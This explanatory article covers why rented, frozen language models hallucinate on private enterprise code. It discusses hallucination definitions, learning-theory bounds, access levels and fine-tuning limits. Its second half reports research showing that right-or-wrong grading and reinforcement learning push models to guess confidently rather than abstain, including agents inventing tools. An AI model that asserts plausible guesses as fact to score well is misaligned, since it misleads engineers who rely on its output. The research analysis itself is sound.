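# Why language models that companies cannot retrain hallucinate in enterprise software tasks, and what stands in the way of fine-tuning

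## Hallucination, frozen models and levels of access

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many companies rent such models from vendors such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the model stays on the vendor's machines. This works well for code that uses popular public software. For private software, the model can produce code that looks clean but calls functions no one at the company wrote, or queries database columns that do not exist. Researchers call this hallucination. The natural remedy seems to be fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data such as the company's own code. A customer who can only send and receive text cannot do this alone.

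### From training to a fixed model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, describes in order.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers and filters a very large body of text and has the model predict it piece by piece. After each wrong prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its general knowledge, including what it knows about public programming libraries. Vendors describe the text only in outline. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text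 that other models generated, with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. The company's web crawler does not open pages that require a password or sign-in, which normally protects a firm's internal code.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check.

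The vendor then releases the model, usually behind an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Some developers also publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models. The weights do not change when the model answers a request. Everything the model receives with the request, from instructions to pasted files, forms its context, which must supply any information the model needs but did not learn in training. An engineer's correction therefore affects later requests only if software includes it in their context.

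A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while people use it. The weights stop changing when the vendor fixes a version for release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of its customer documentation, states that each model ID refers to a single snapshot, that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind it, and that an improved version gets a new ID. Results can still change for anyone who tests a model over several months. Some short names for older Anthropic models are pointers that move to the newest snapshot. The systems around the weights, such as the request router and the safety classifiers, can also change, which may shift the answers slightly even when the weights are the same.

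### What counts as hallucination

In a hypothetical example, a company keeps its accounts with its own ledger library, in which every invoice has a method `settle()` that records payment. An engineer asks a model for code that closes an invoice once the money has arrived, and the model writes `invoice.markPaid()`. The library has no method by that name, though the name is sensible and many programmers would have chosen it.

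*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Plausibility matters because a wrong date in the right format is more likely to mislead a reader than a garbled string. For software, it helps to widen the definition slightly to include plausible output that is unsupported, since a model can also make claims about a private system that nothing in its training or context supports.

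Some hallucinations contradict the prompt. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. Others contradict facts about the world, as the birthdays did. An output can also be factually correct and still contradict the prompt. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context says Google was founded in 2001, but the model correctly answers 1998. Whether a company should mind depends on whether it wanted the model to follow the document or the historical facts.

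*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) builds that dependence into its definition. The word began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and later spread to factual errors of every kind, so two researchers can now disagree about whether the same answer is a hallucination. Under the paper's definition, the evaluator names a reference world W, which is whatever counts as true for the task (a document, a database, a program), and a conflict policy P, which determines which source to follow when two conflict. A truth function T then marks each claim c in the output for input x as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. Unknown claims do not count, so this definition is narrower than the one above.

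For the ledger, the reference world is the library as it stands in the company's repository today. General programming convention doesn't count, even if many public accounting packages use a method called `markPaid()`. If the engineer pasted the library's source into the request, the model's code contradicted the prompt as well as the reference world. Otherwise, it contradicted only the reference world. The same line of code needs different remedies in the two cases because the model had the relevant information only in the first.

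Many papers call the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic, but definitions of "extrinsic" vary. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the term originally meant a statement that the source text could not verify, while the more recent benchmark HalluLens uses it for responses that the model's expected pretraining knowledge does not support. HalluLens's definition fits private software badly. Pretraining supports neither `markPaid()` nor `settle()` as a method of the company's invoices, so a lucky guess at the right name would be as unsupported as the wrong one. The labels "contradicts the prompt" and "contradicts the world" are plainer and avoid this problem.

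### Invented code and ordinary bugs

Programs fail for many reasons, most of them unrelated to hallucination. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) proposes testing whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what the code is grounded in. A loop that stops one item too early could be repaired this way, so it is not a hallucination. The algorithm and the functions it uses are real. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination because that module does not exist, and the code can only be fixed by replacing the import.

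Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They treat existing libraries, APIs and any context the user supplied as the facts of the world. They count non-existent libraries, functions and parameters as hallucinations, along with data types that contradict a library's definitions. By contrast, they compare a syntax error to a grammatical mistake, which breaks the rules of the language but asserts nothing about the world. One of their real cases of hallucination is a call to `CountVectorizer`, a text-processing tool, with the option `punctuation_pattern`, which sounds plausible but does not exist.

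Applied to the invented ledger library, the distinction comes out like this:

| What the model writes | What is wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| `import ledger_payments` | The company has no such library | Invented library |
| `invoice.markPaid()` | Invoices have no such method | Invented function |
| `invoice.settle(notify=True)` | `settle()` takes no such option | Invented parameter |
| `invoice.settle()` in a loop that skips the last invoice | The method is real, the loop is wrong | Ordinary bug |
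| `invoice.settle(` | The closing bracket is missing | Ordinary bug (syntax error) |

Hallucinations can be divided more finely, and some of the divisions point to different repairs. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a study of code that moves programs from an old API to a new one, separates invented standalone names from errors that depend on the object. The second group includes real methods called on the wrong object and methods that don't exist anywhere. `markPaid()` is a method that doesn't exist anywhere, unless another of the company's objects, such as a subscription, has a method with that name.

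A name that looks invented may also come from another version of the library. *LibEvoBench* (2026) checks each name a model produces against a record of every observed version of a library, and sorts the wrong ones into three classes: names that never existed, names that exist but are the wrong choice, and names that belong to another version. If the company had renamed `markPaid()` to `settle()` last spring, the model's code would be out of date, which would explain the name without assuming that the model invented it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give `use_line_collection`, an option for a plotting function in Matplotlib, as an example of an imaginary parameter, but Matplotlib had that option for several releases before dropping it.

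Some definitions of hallucination are broader. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes code that ignores the request, such as a bubble sort where the user wanted a merge sort, and code that fails because of the machine it runs on. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues that works at the level of whole repositories and adds conflicts with the surrounding project, the category closest to a company's situation.

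Published rates depend heavily on such choices. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report non-existent library features in 8.1 to 40% of responses, although their results for one small model on one benchmark go as low as 5.4%. They identified these cases by four types of Python error. When they inspected a sample by hand, they traced more than a third of the apparent hallucinations on two of their three benchmarks to ambiguous task descriptions. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open models, all well behind current systems. The figures establish that the problem is real and easy to miscount, but they are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would write `markPaid()`.

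### Enterprise software tasks

An enterprise software task is a job whose correct answer depends on code, schemas or rules that one company keeps private. The most familiar case is writing code against a private API, as in the ledger example. Gao and colleagues say hallucination is more likely with private codebases and proprietary APIs because the model has had too little exposure to them.

A model writing a database query can invent a column, just as it can invent a library method. The database will reject a column that is not in its schema, which is the list of tables and columns. But if a query uses real columns and misstates a company rule, such as which invoices count as overdue, the database will run it and return a wrong total.

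Workflow definitions are structured files that specify which steps an automation system runs and in what order. A model writing one can invent a step type or a field that the system does not support.

The last case is tool calls by agents, which are models with surrounding software that lets them plan, use tools and act over many steps. An agent can call a tool it does not have, or pass an argument the tool does not accept. Liu and colleagues describe how the idea of hallucination has widened to cover such actions, which researchers now judge against the agent's instructions, the history of its actions and the observed state of its environment. In this sense, an agent hallucinates if it reports an invoice as settled when the log records a failed call, even if every method name it used was real.

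### What the user can see and change

What a company can do about these problems depends on how much of the model it can access. *BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into three levels, based on whether the user can see the model's weights and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) uses the same three levels, but at the fullest level the user also sees the model's internal activity.

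| Access | What the user sees | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Text, token probabilities, weights and internal activity | The context, the treatment of the output, and the weights |
| Grey-box | Text and some token probabilities | The context and the treatment of the output, with probabilities as a guide |
| Black-box | Text only | The context and the treatment of the output |

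The level of access depends more on how a company runs or rents a model than on the model itself. A company has white-box access to an open-weight model it runs on its own servers, but black-box access if it rents the same model through an interface that returns only text. Grey-box access varies by vendor, so a company has to check what its own interface provides. Sun and colleagues found that token probabilities were unavailable for the leading commercial models at the time. Wilson and Akrout describe them as commonly available through commercial interfaces, but still call methods that need them impractical for many commercial models.

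Hosted fine-tuning does not fit neatly into one category in the table. The customer uploads training data and the vendor adjusts the model's weights, which the customer never sees. Sun and colleagues note that the customer controls only a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data. With white-box access, a company can fine-tune as it likes, either by adjusting all the weights or by using a method that needs fewer computing resources, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

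A company that cannot change a model's weights has to supply private facts through the context. The usual method is retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents, such as the company's code and manuals, and adds the results to the context before the model answers. In the ledger example, retrieval would ideally find the file that defines `settle()`.

Token probabilities carry some information about the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often its answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Such a model could in principle abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence in `markPaid()` is low. With black-box access, the engineer sees only the finished line of code, in which a guessed method looks the same as one that appeared many times in the training data.

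## First explanation: the facts were never in the training data

The simplest explanation for `markPaid()` is that the model never saw the ledger library. Nothing in its training could have taught it that invoices have a method called `settle()`, so it produced a likely name instead. Learning theorists have proved that a model that closely matches its training text will produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if every sentence in that text is true. The rate depends on how many facts the text contains only once. Private facts, which the text does not contain at all, are a harder case that the theorems do not quite cover.

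### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without ever having seen it. An arbitrary fact, such as Alexa Wilkins having eaten a tuna sandwich at a certain shop last Tuesday, follows from no rule, so a model can only know it from text that reports it. Method names are mostly arbitrary too. The ledger library could have called the same method `settle()`, `markPaid()` or `close()`.

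Statisticians can estimate how much a training set is missing, even though nobody can list the missing facts. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953, uses the share of observations that occur exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

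Kalai and Vempala apply this to an idealised training set of n documents. Each document is an independent draw and contains at most one fact, none of them is false, and the world does not change. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The last two terms are usually tiny. With a billion documents, 7/√n is about 0.0002, and the other term is small because for every true report of what somebody ate for lunch, there are vastly more false ones that sound just as plausible. Miscalibration here concerns what the model generates. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the text it learned from.

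A calibrated model must assign some probability to facts it has not seen, because new facts keep appearing in the kind of text it imitates. Under the paper's regularity assumption, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for favoring the true ones. Since false unseen statements far outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

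The bound does not explain why models invent references to papers, because most references to published papers appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. The same is probably true of popular programming libraries, whose functions appear in thousands of files, while a function from an obscure public package might appear in only one.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the singleton rate when a model is miscalibrated,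 and miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate.

They then fine-tuned four small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies and again found less hallucination where fewer facts were singletons. They also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times each, late in the training of the smallest T5 model, cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. These models are far smaller than the ones vendors now sell, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

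### Generating and classifying

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers errors more generally and includes prompts and "I don't know" answers in its analysis. Its main idea is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that cannot tell people's correct birthdays from incorrect ones will not reliably generate correct ones.

The paper divides plausible statements into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The "Is-It-Valid" problem is to label a statement as one or the other. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution p, which contains only valid statements. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely.

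Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. The model, which the paper writes as p̂, gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). If that probability is greater than 1/|E|, the classifier labels the statement valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its output evenly over the errors. For a base model, meaning one that has gone through pretraining only, the following then holds:

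err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model mislabels when it serves as the classifier.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold with the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements, and takes the difference.

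The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. The first is accepting a false statement. Such a statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. The share of the model's own output that falls below the threshold must then be within δ of 30%. Valid statements can contribute only a little to that share, at most |V|/|E|, because each one below the threshold has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest is errors. Adding the two cases together gives the bound.

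Birthdays provide a convenient example, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the model mislabels 40% of the test statements and δ is 0.02, then

err ≥ 2 × 0.4 − 1/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.78

If a model mislabels 40% of birthdays, at least 78% of the birthdays it generates are wrong. Mislabelling 40% is only slightly better than tossing a coin, so the model has learned very little about birthdays. If it mislabelled 1%, the right-hand side of the bound would fall just below zero, and the bound would not rule out any error rate.

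All of this depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small, because the training loss penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model put too much or too little of its output above the threshold, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a single factor would reduce the loss. δ equals the slope of the loss in that direction, which is zero at a minimum. There is also some direct evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration of free generation.

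The singleton bound is a special case of this result. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The figure is approximate because the bound includes a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The correction is around 0.005 for a billion examples and 0.12 for a million, but for ten thousand it is 0.9, which is too large for the bound to be of much use.

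For large N, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorises every answer in its training text, picks a possible answer at random for other questions, and outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the text. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

### From rare facts to private ones

The singleton rate describes the training data, where `settle()` never appears, so the bound does not apply directly to the ledger library. One step in its proof still applies, though. A model's output about a fact absent from its training data cannot depend on what that fact is. We can therefore treat the answer as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, its judgements on the Is-It-Valid test for that fact will be right half the time on average.

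Suppose a company has 1,000 private methods, each equally likely to have any of eight names. The model can generate all eight, but its training data doesn't show which one the company chose. If it always answers, it will get about 125 names right and 875 wrong, give or take about ten. A larger model, or longer training on the same public text, would do no better.

The 2025 paper's theorem for multiple-choice questions gives the same figure. With C choices and one right answer, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the misclassification rate of the best available classifier. If training without the names can produce no classifier better than a coin toss, the error rate with eight choices is at least 2 × 7/8 × 1/2, or 875 errors in 1,000.

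The assumption of equal likelihood matters a great deal here because real names are more predictable than it implies. Companies tend to follow public conventions, so a programmer who has seen `createInvoice()` and `createCustomer()` can make a good guess at `createRefund()`. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) challenges the same assumption in the original theory. They note that a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true.

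They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that are plausible given the training data but may be true or false. Each is true with a probability between α and β. When a model generates statements from this frontier, the ratio of true statements to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). Setting both probabilities to 1/8 gives one correct name for every seven wrong ones, as in the example. If the company's conventions were familiar enough to give each guess a 1/2 chance of being right, the model would get 500 names right.

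Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct proposals. So the same tendency to go beyond the training data that leads a model to write `markPaid()` also leads it to correct guesses. A company with conventional names should see more correct guesses than a company with unusual ones.

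*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the argument, contrasts one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. This would explain why hallucinated code looks clean. Bracket placement and naming style recur across millions of public files, so the model has learned both. The name `markPaid()` follows the usual conventions and is wrong only in the detail specific to one company.

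These proofs do not cover a company's requests. They assume that prompts at run time come from the same distribution as prompts in training, and a request about the ledger library does not. Kalai and colleagues list such shifts as a further source of error but do not derive an error rate for them. The argument for a small δ also applies only to text like the training text, so a model that is well calibrated on public code could be badly calibrated on private code. The theorems concern base models, while companies mostly rent post-trained models.

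The only claim that still holds under the extension is that a model cannot beat the odds of guessing correctly when a name is in neither its training data nor its context. This claim doesn't require a theorem. The 12.5% success rate is simple arithmetic that depends on the number of plausible names and assumes the model always answers. Actual error rates on private APIs have to be measured.

### Facts that changed after training

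Kalai and Vempala assume that the world does not change, and they name outdated training data as a separate cause of hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) also list "temporal decay" as a data problem in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. In software, training data usually becomes outdated when a new version of a library is released.

Suppose a popular charting library renames a function after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the old name appears in 10,000 of the model's training files. By the singleton measure, the model should be reliable on this function, but it has learned only the old name. It will write that name with high confidence, and every such call will fail on the new version. Guessing among eight names would do better, since it would succeed one time in eight. The outdated name is also harder to catch than a guess, which low confidence can reveal.

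A change shortly before the training cutoff causes a milder problem. If the training files contain the old name 9,000 times and the new one 1,000 times, a model that reproduces those frequencies will write the old name nine times out of ten, unless something in the request indicates the version. A new function may appear in only one or two files, which makes it a singleton or close to one.

A frozen model's weights do not change, so its knowledge of public libraries becomes more outdated with every release. By December 2026, Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, has missed about seven months of updates to those libraries. Private code changes too, but a model that never saw the code cannot recall an old version of it. A model fine-tuned on the company's repository could then recall outdated code, because it would have learned the code as it stood on one day.

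### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no amount of training data could eliminate hallucination. If they are right, missing facts are not its only cause. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input, and they define a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's on any input.

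Their proof is a version of the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then constructs f so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. If f's answer to each input sᵢ differs from the answers of all the models up to hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The argument works for any architecture and any training data.

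The proof is valid, but it chooses the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, and nobody designs an accounting library that way. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely give a user an error, because an infinite set of inputs may have a very small probability. For example, if someone draws the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, the infinitely many numbers above 20 together come up less than once in a million draws on average. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this second point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

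Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even though the set of inputs that cause it stays infinite. Their proof uses a deliberately crude program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for everything else. This can require an enormous amount of data, since just 26 letters and a space can form more than 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters. The researchers accept this because their aim is to show that the diagonal argument does not explain practical failures, which they conclude are caused by the data or the algorithm.

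Their result also requires training examples with correct answers, drawn from the same distribution as the users' questions. A vendor can't meet that condition for private code by collecting more public text. So for the ledger library, the reply to Xu and colleagues supports the explanation that the facts were never in the training data.

In OpenAI's summary of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A program with a database of known answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues would still count its refusals as hallucinations wherever the ground-truth function f has some other answer. Mohsin and colleagues repeat the diagonal proof and conclude that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible. They describe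 a refusal on an undecidable problem as revealing incompleteness.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a refusal counts as a failure. For software work, it seems better to count refusals separately from invented answers. An engineer who reads "I don't know what this method is called" can look it up in a minute, while an invented method may take an afternoon to debug.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the Is-It-Valid bound. Training text rarely says "I don't know", so δ is close to 1 for this model and the bound allows an error rate of zero. But a calibrated base model abstains only about as often as its training text does. In public code that is probably almost never, because programmers look up a method's name before they publish the file. Kalai and Vempala say that their bound does not make hallucination inevitable, because post-training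 can lower the hallucination rate while making the model less calibrated. For instance, it could teach the model to abstain far more often. Missing facts explain why the model's guess at a private name is usually wrong, but not why a model still guesses after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the way developers grade answers.

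## Second explanation: training and grading reward guessing

Students who don't know an answer on an exam usually guess, because a wrong answer loses no more points than a blank. In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess for the same reason. Developers mostly test models by counting right answers, and a model that guesses gets more of them than an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure.

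### The arithmetic of a guess

In the earlier example of eight equally likely method names, a guess has a 12.5% chance of being right. If the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either an invented name or "I don't know", a guess earns 0.125 points more on average than "I don't know".

Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response to a question, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, gives at least one response a 1, and always gives abstentions a 0. Some answer must then have a better than zero chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. This also applies to models that can search documents. When the search finds nothing useful, the model's best guess still scores higher on average than admitting it doesn't know.

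Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model writes a patch for a real software project and is graded on whether the patch passes the project's unit tests. A patch that calls an invented method will probably fail, but so will a note explaining that the model could not find the method. Trying the invented name therefore doesn't lower the model's score.

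Grading that counts only right answers can hide large differences in how often models are wrong. OpenAI designed GPT-5 mini-thinking to admit uncertainty much more often than the older o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. On one test, the newer model abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* reports. The newer model therefore got 22% right and o4-mini got 24%. A leaderboard based on right answers alone would rank o4-mini slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

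Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For the 12.5% guess, the scores come out like this:

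| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.75 |

A threshold of zero is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. (The paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some school exams already subtract points for errors, and so do some hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the mainstream benchmarks, because a few tests that reward honesty would have little effect while many more reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They call this ability behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. A company could put the same instruction in its own requests, but it would help only if the model could tell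 an answer with a 12% chance of being right from one with a 90% chance.

A benchmark score affects a model's weights only if developers choose and train their models with that score in mind. This step is the weak point of the argument. It seems likely, given how prominently developers publish their scores, but the paper argues for it without testing it. Experiments that use the grade directly as the training reward provide better evidence.

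### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

An early warning came in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. The finding covered only multiple-choice questions, but there is a simple reason to expect the same effect on other tasks.

Suppose the evidence available to a model gives `markPaid()` a 30% chance of being the right name and seven other names a 10% chance each. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model writes `markPaid()` 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If later training gives 1 point for the right name and 0 for a wrong one, answering in those proportions scores 0.16 points on average, whereas writing `markPaid()` every time scores 0.3. This training therefore pushes the probability of writing `markPaid()` towards 100%, although the name still has a 30% chance of being right. Developers often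 add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits the shift but does not remove the incentive.

The effect on abstention is easier to measure. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models to answer factual questions and compared two rewards. The binary reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward was the same except that abstaining scored 0.

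The training method samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With the binary reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so training never makes it more likely. With the ternary reward, "I don't know" scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5.

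The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, answering questions from the CRAG benchmark without documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The binary reward produced fewer than three extra right answers per hundred questions and almost thirteen extra wrong ones. The ternary reward cut errors by nearly two thirds and reduced right answers by about one per hundred. When Wei and colleagues supplied retrieved documents, the ternary reward reduced errors from 43.5 to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8 to 56.6%. This is the best evidence for the second explanation, because changing the reward for abstaining was enough to change how often the same model guessed. However, the models are much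 smaller than the ones companies rent, and the questions are about general facts.

### Reasoning training and missing information

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The mathematics and coding problems they often use for this nearly always have a solution, so a model in training rarely benefits from noticing that information is missing from a problem.

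Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and rewarded only correct solutions. They then tested the models on altered problems that could not be solved. After training, none of the models refused more than 2% of these. In one problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The original version says the list starts at 1. The altered version omits this, which leaves infinitely many solutions, but a trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

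Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the models now refused 73% to 90% of the altered test problems, while the smallest still refused 1%. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by five points or less.

The three models also refused 70 to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. But every question in that set was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The models also earned no reward for abstaining on solvable problems that they could not solve. Naming a private method is closer to that case, since a right answer exists but the model doesn't know it.

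Agents face a similar problem when they lack a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a request for the current time in a particular village, but withheld the tool. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, hallucinated in 34.8% of cases, meaning that it made up a tool and its output. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised the rate to 90.2% when the model had to reason in writing before acting, and to 41.4% without the written reasoning. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also increased tool hallucination.

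Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step. But the model trained with reasoning also learned the training task much better. Its score on that task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model trained without reasoning. Some of the difference may therefore come from having learned more thoroughly that calling a tool leads to reward.

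Reasoning raised hallucination less in newer models that can switch it on and off. With no tool available, switching it on raised the rate from 4.1 to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 5.1 to 8.8% in Qwen3-32B. The increase was larger when Qwen3-8B had an irrelevant tool available, from 36.2 to 56.8%. Reasoning does seem to make these models more likely to act, but the jump to 90% was found in one model trained with one method.

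### Post-training that reduces hallucination

Post-training can also reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and related methods did so, particularly for conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This reduction may not extend to private code, because people who judge answers can recognise a popular myth and mark it down, but are less likely to notice a wrong method name in a library they have never seen.

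RLHF had mixed results in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Without documents, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on CRAG from 44.5% to 35.3%, but the model's average error rate over four benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 57.8%. With documents, the average fell from 54.1% to 49.6%. Yin and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It reduced tool hallucination considerably, whereas instructions in the prompt had barely helped. However, the model also became worse at its tasks.

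OpenAI's own figures show that reasoning models do not necessarily hallucinate more than other models. In 2025, OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT responses contained at least one major factual error when the models could browse the web. The rate was 22.0% for o3, a reasoning model, and 4.8% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The faster gpt-5-main, from the same generation as gpt-5-thinking, had a higher rate of 11.6%. Browsing will have helped all three models, so the comparison is less informative about how they perform when they cannot look things up.

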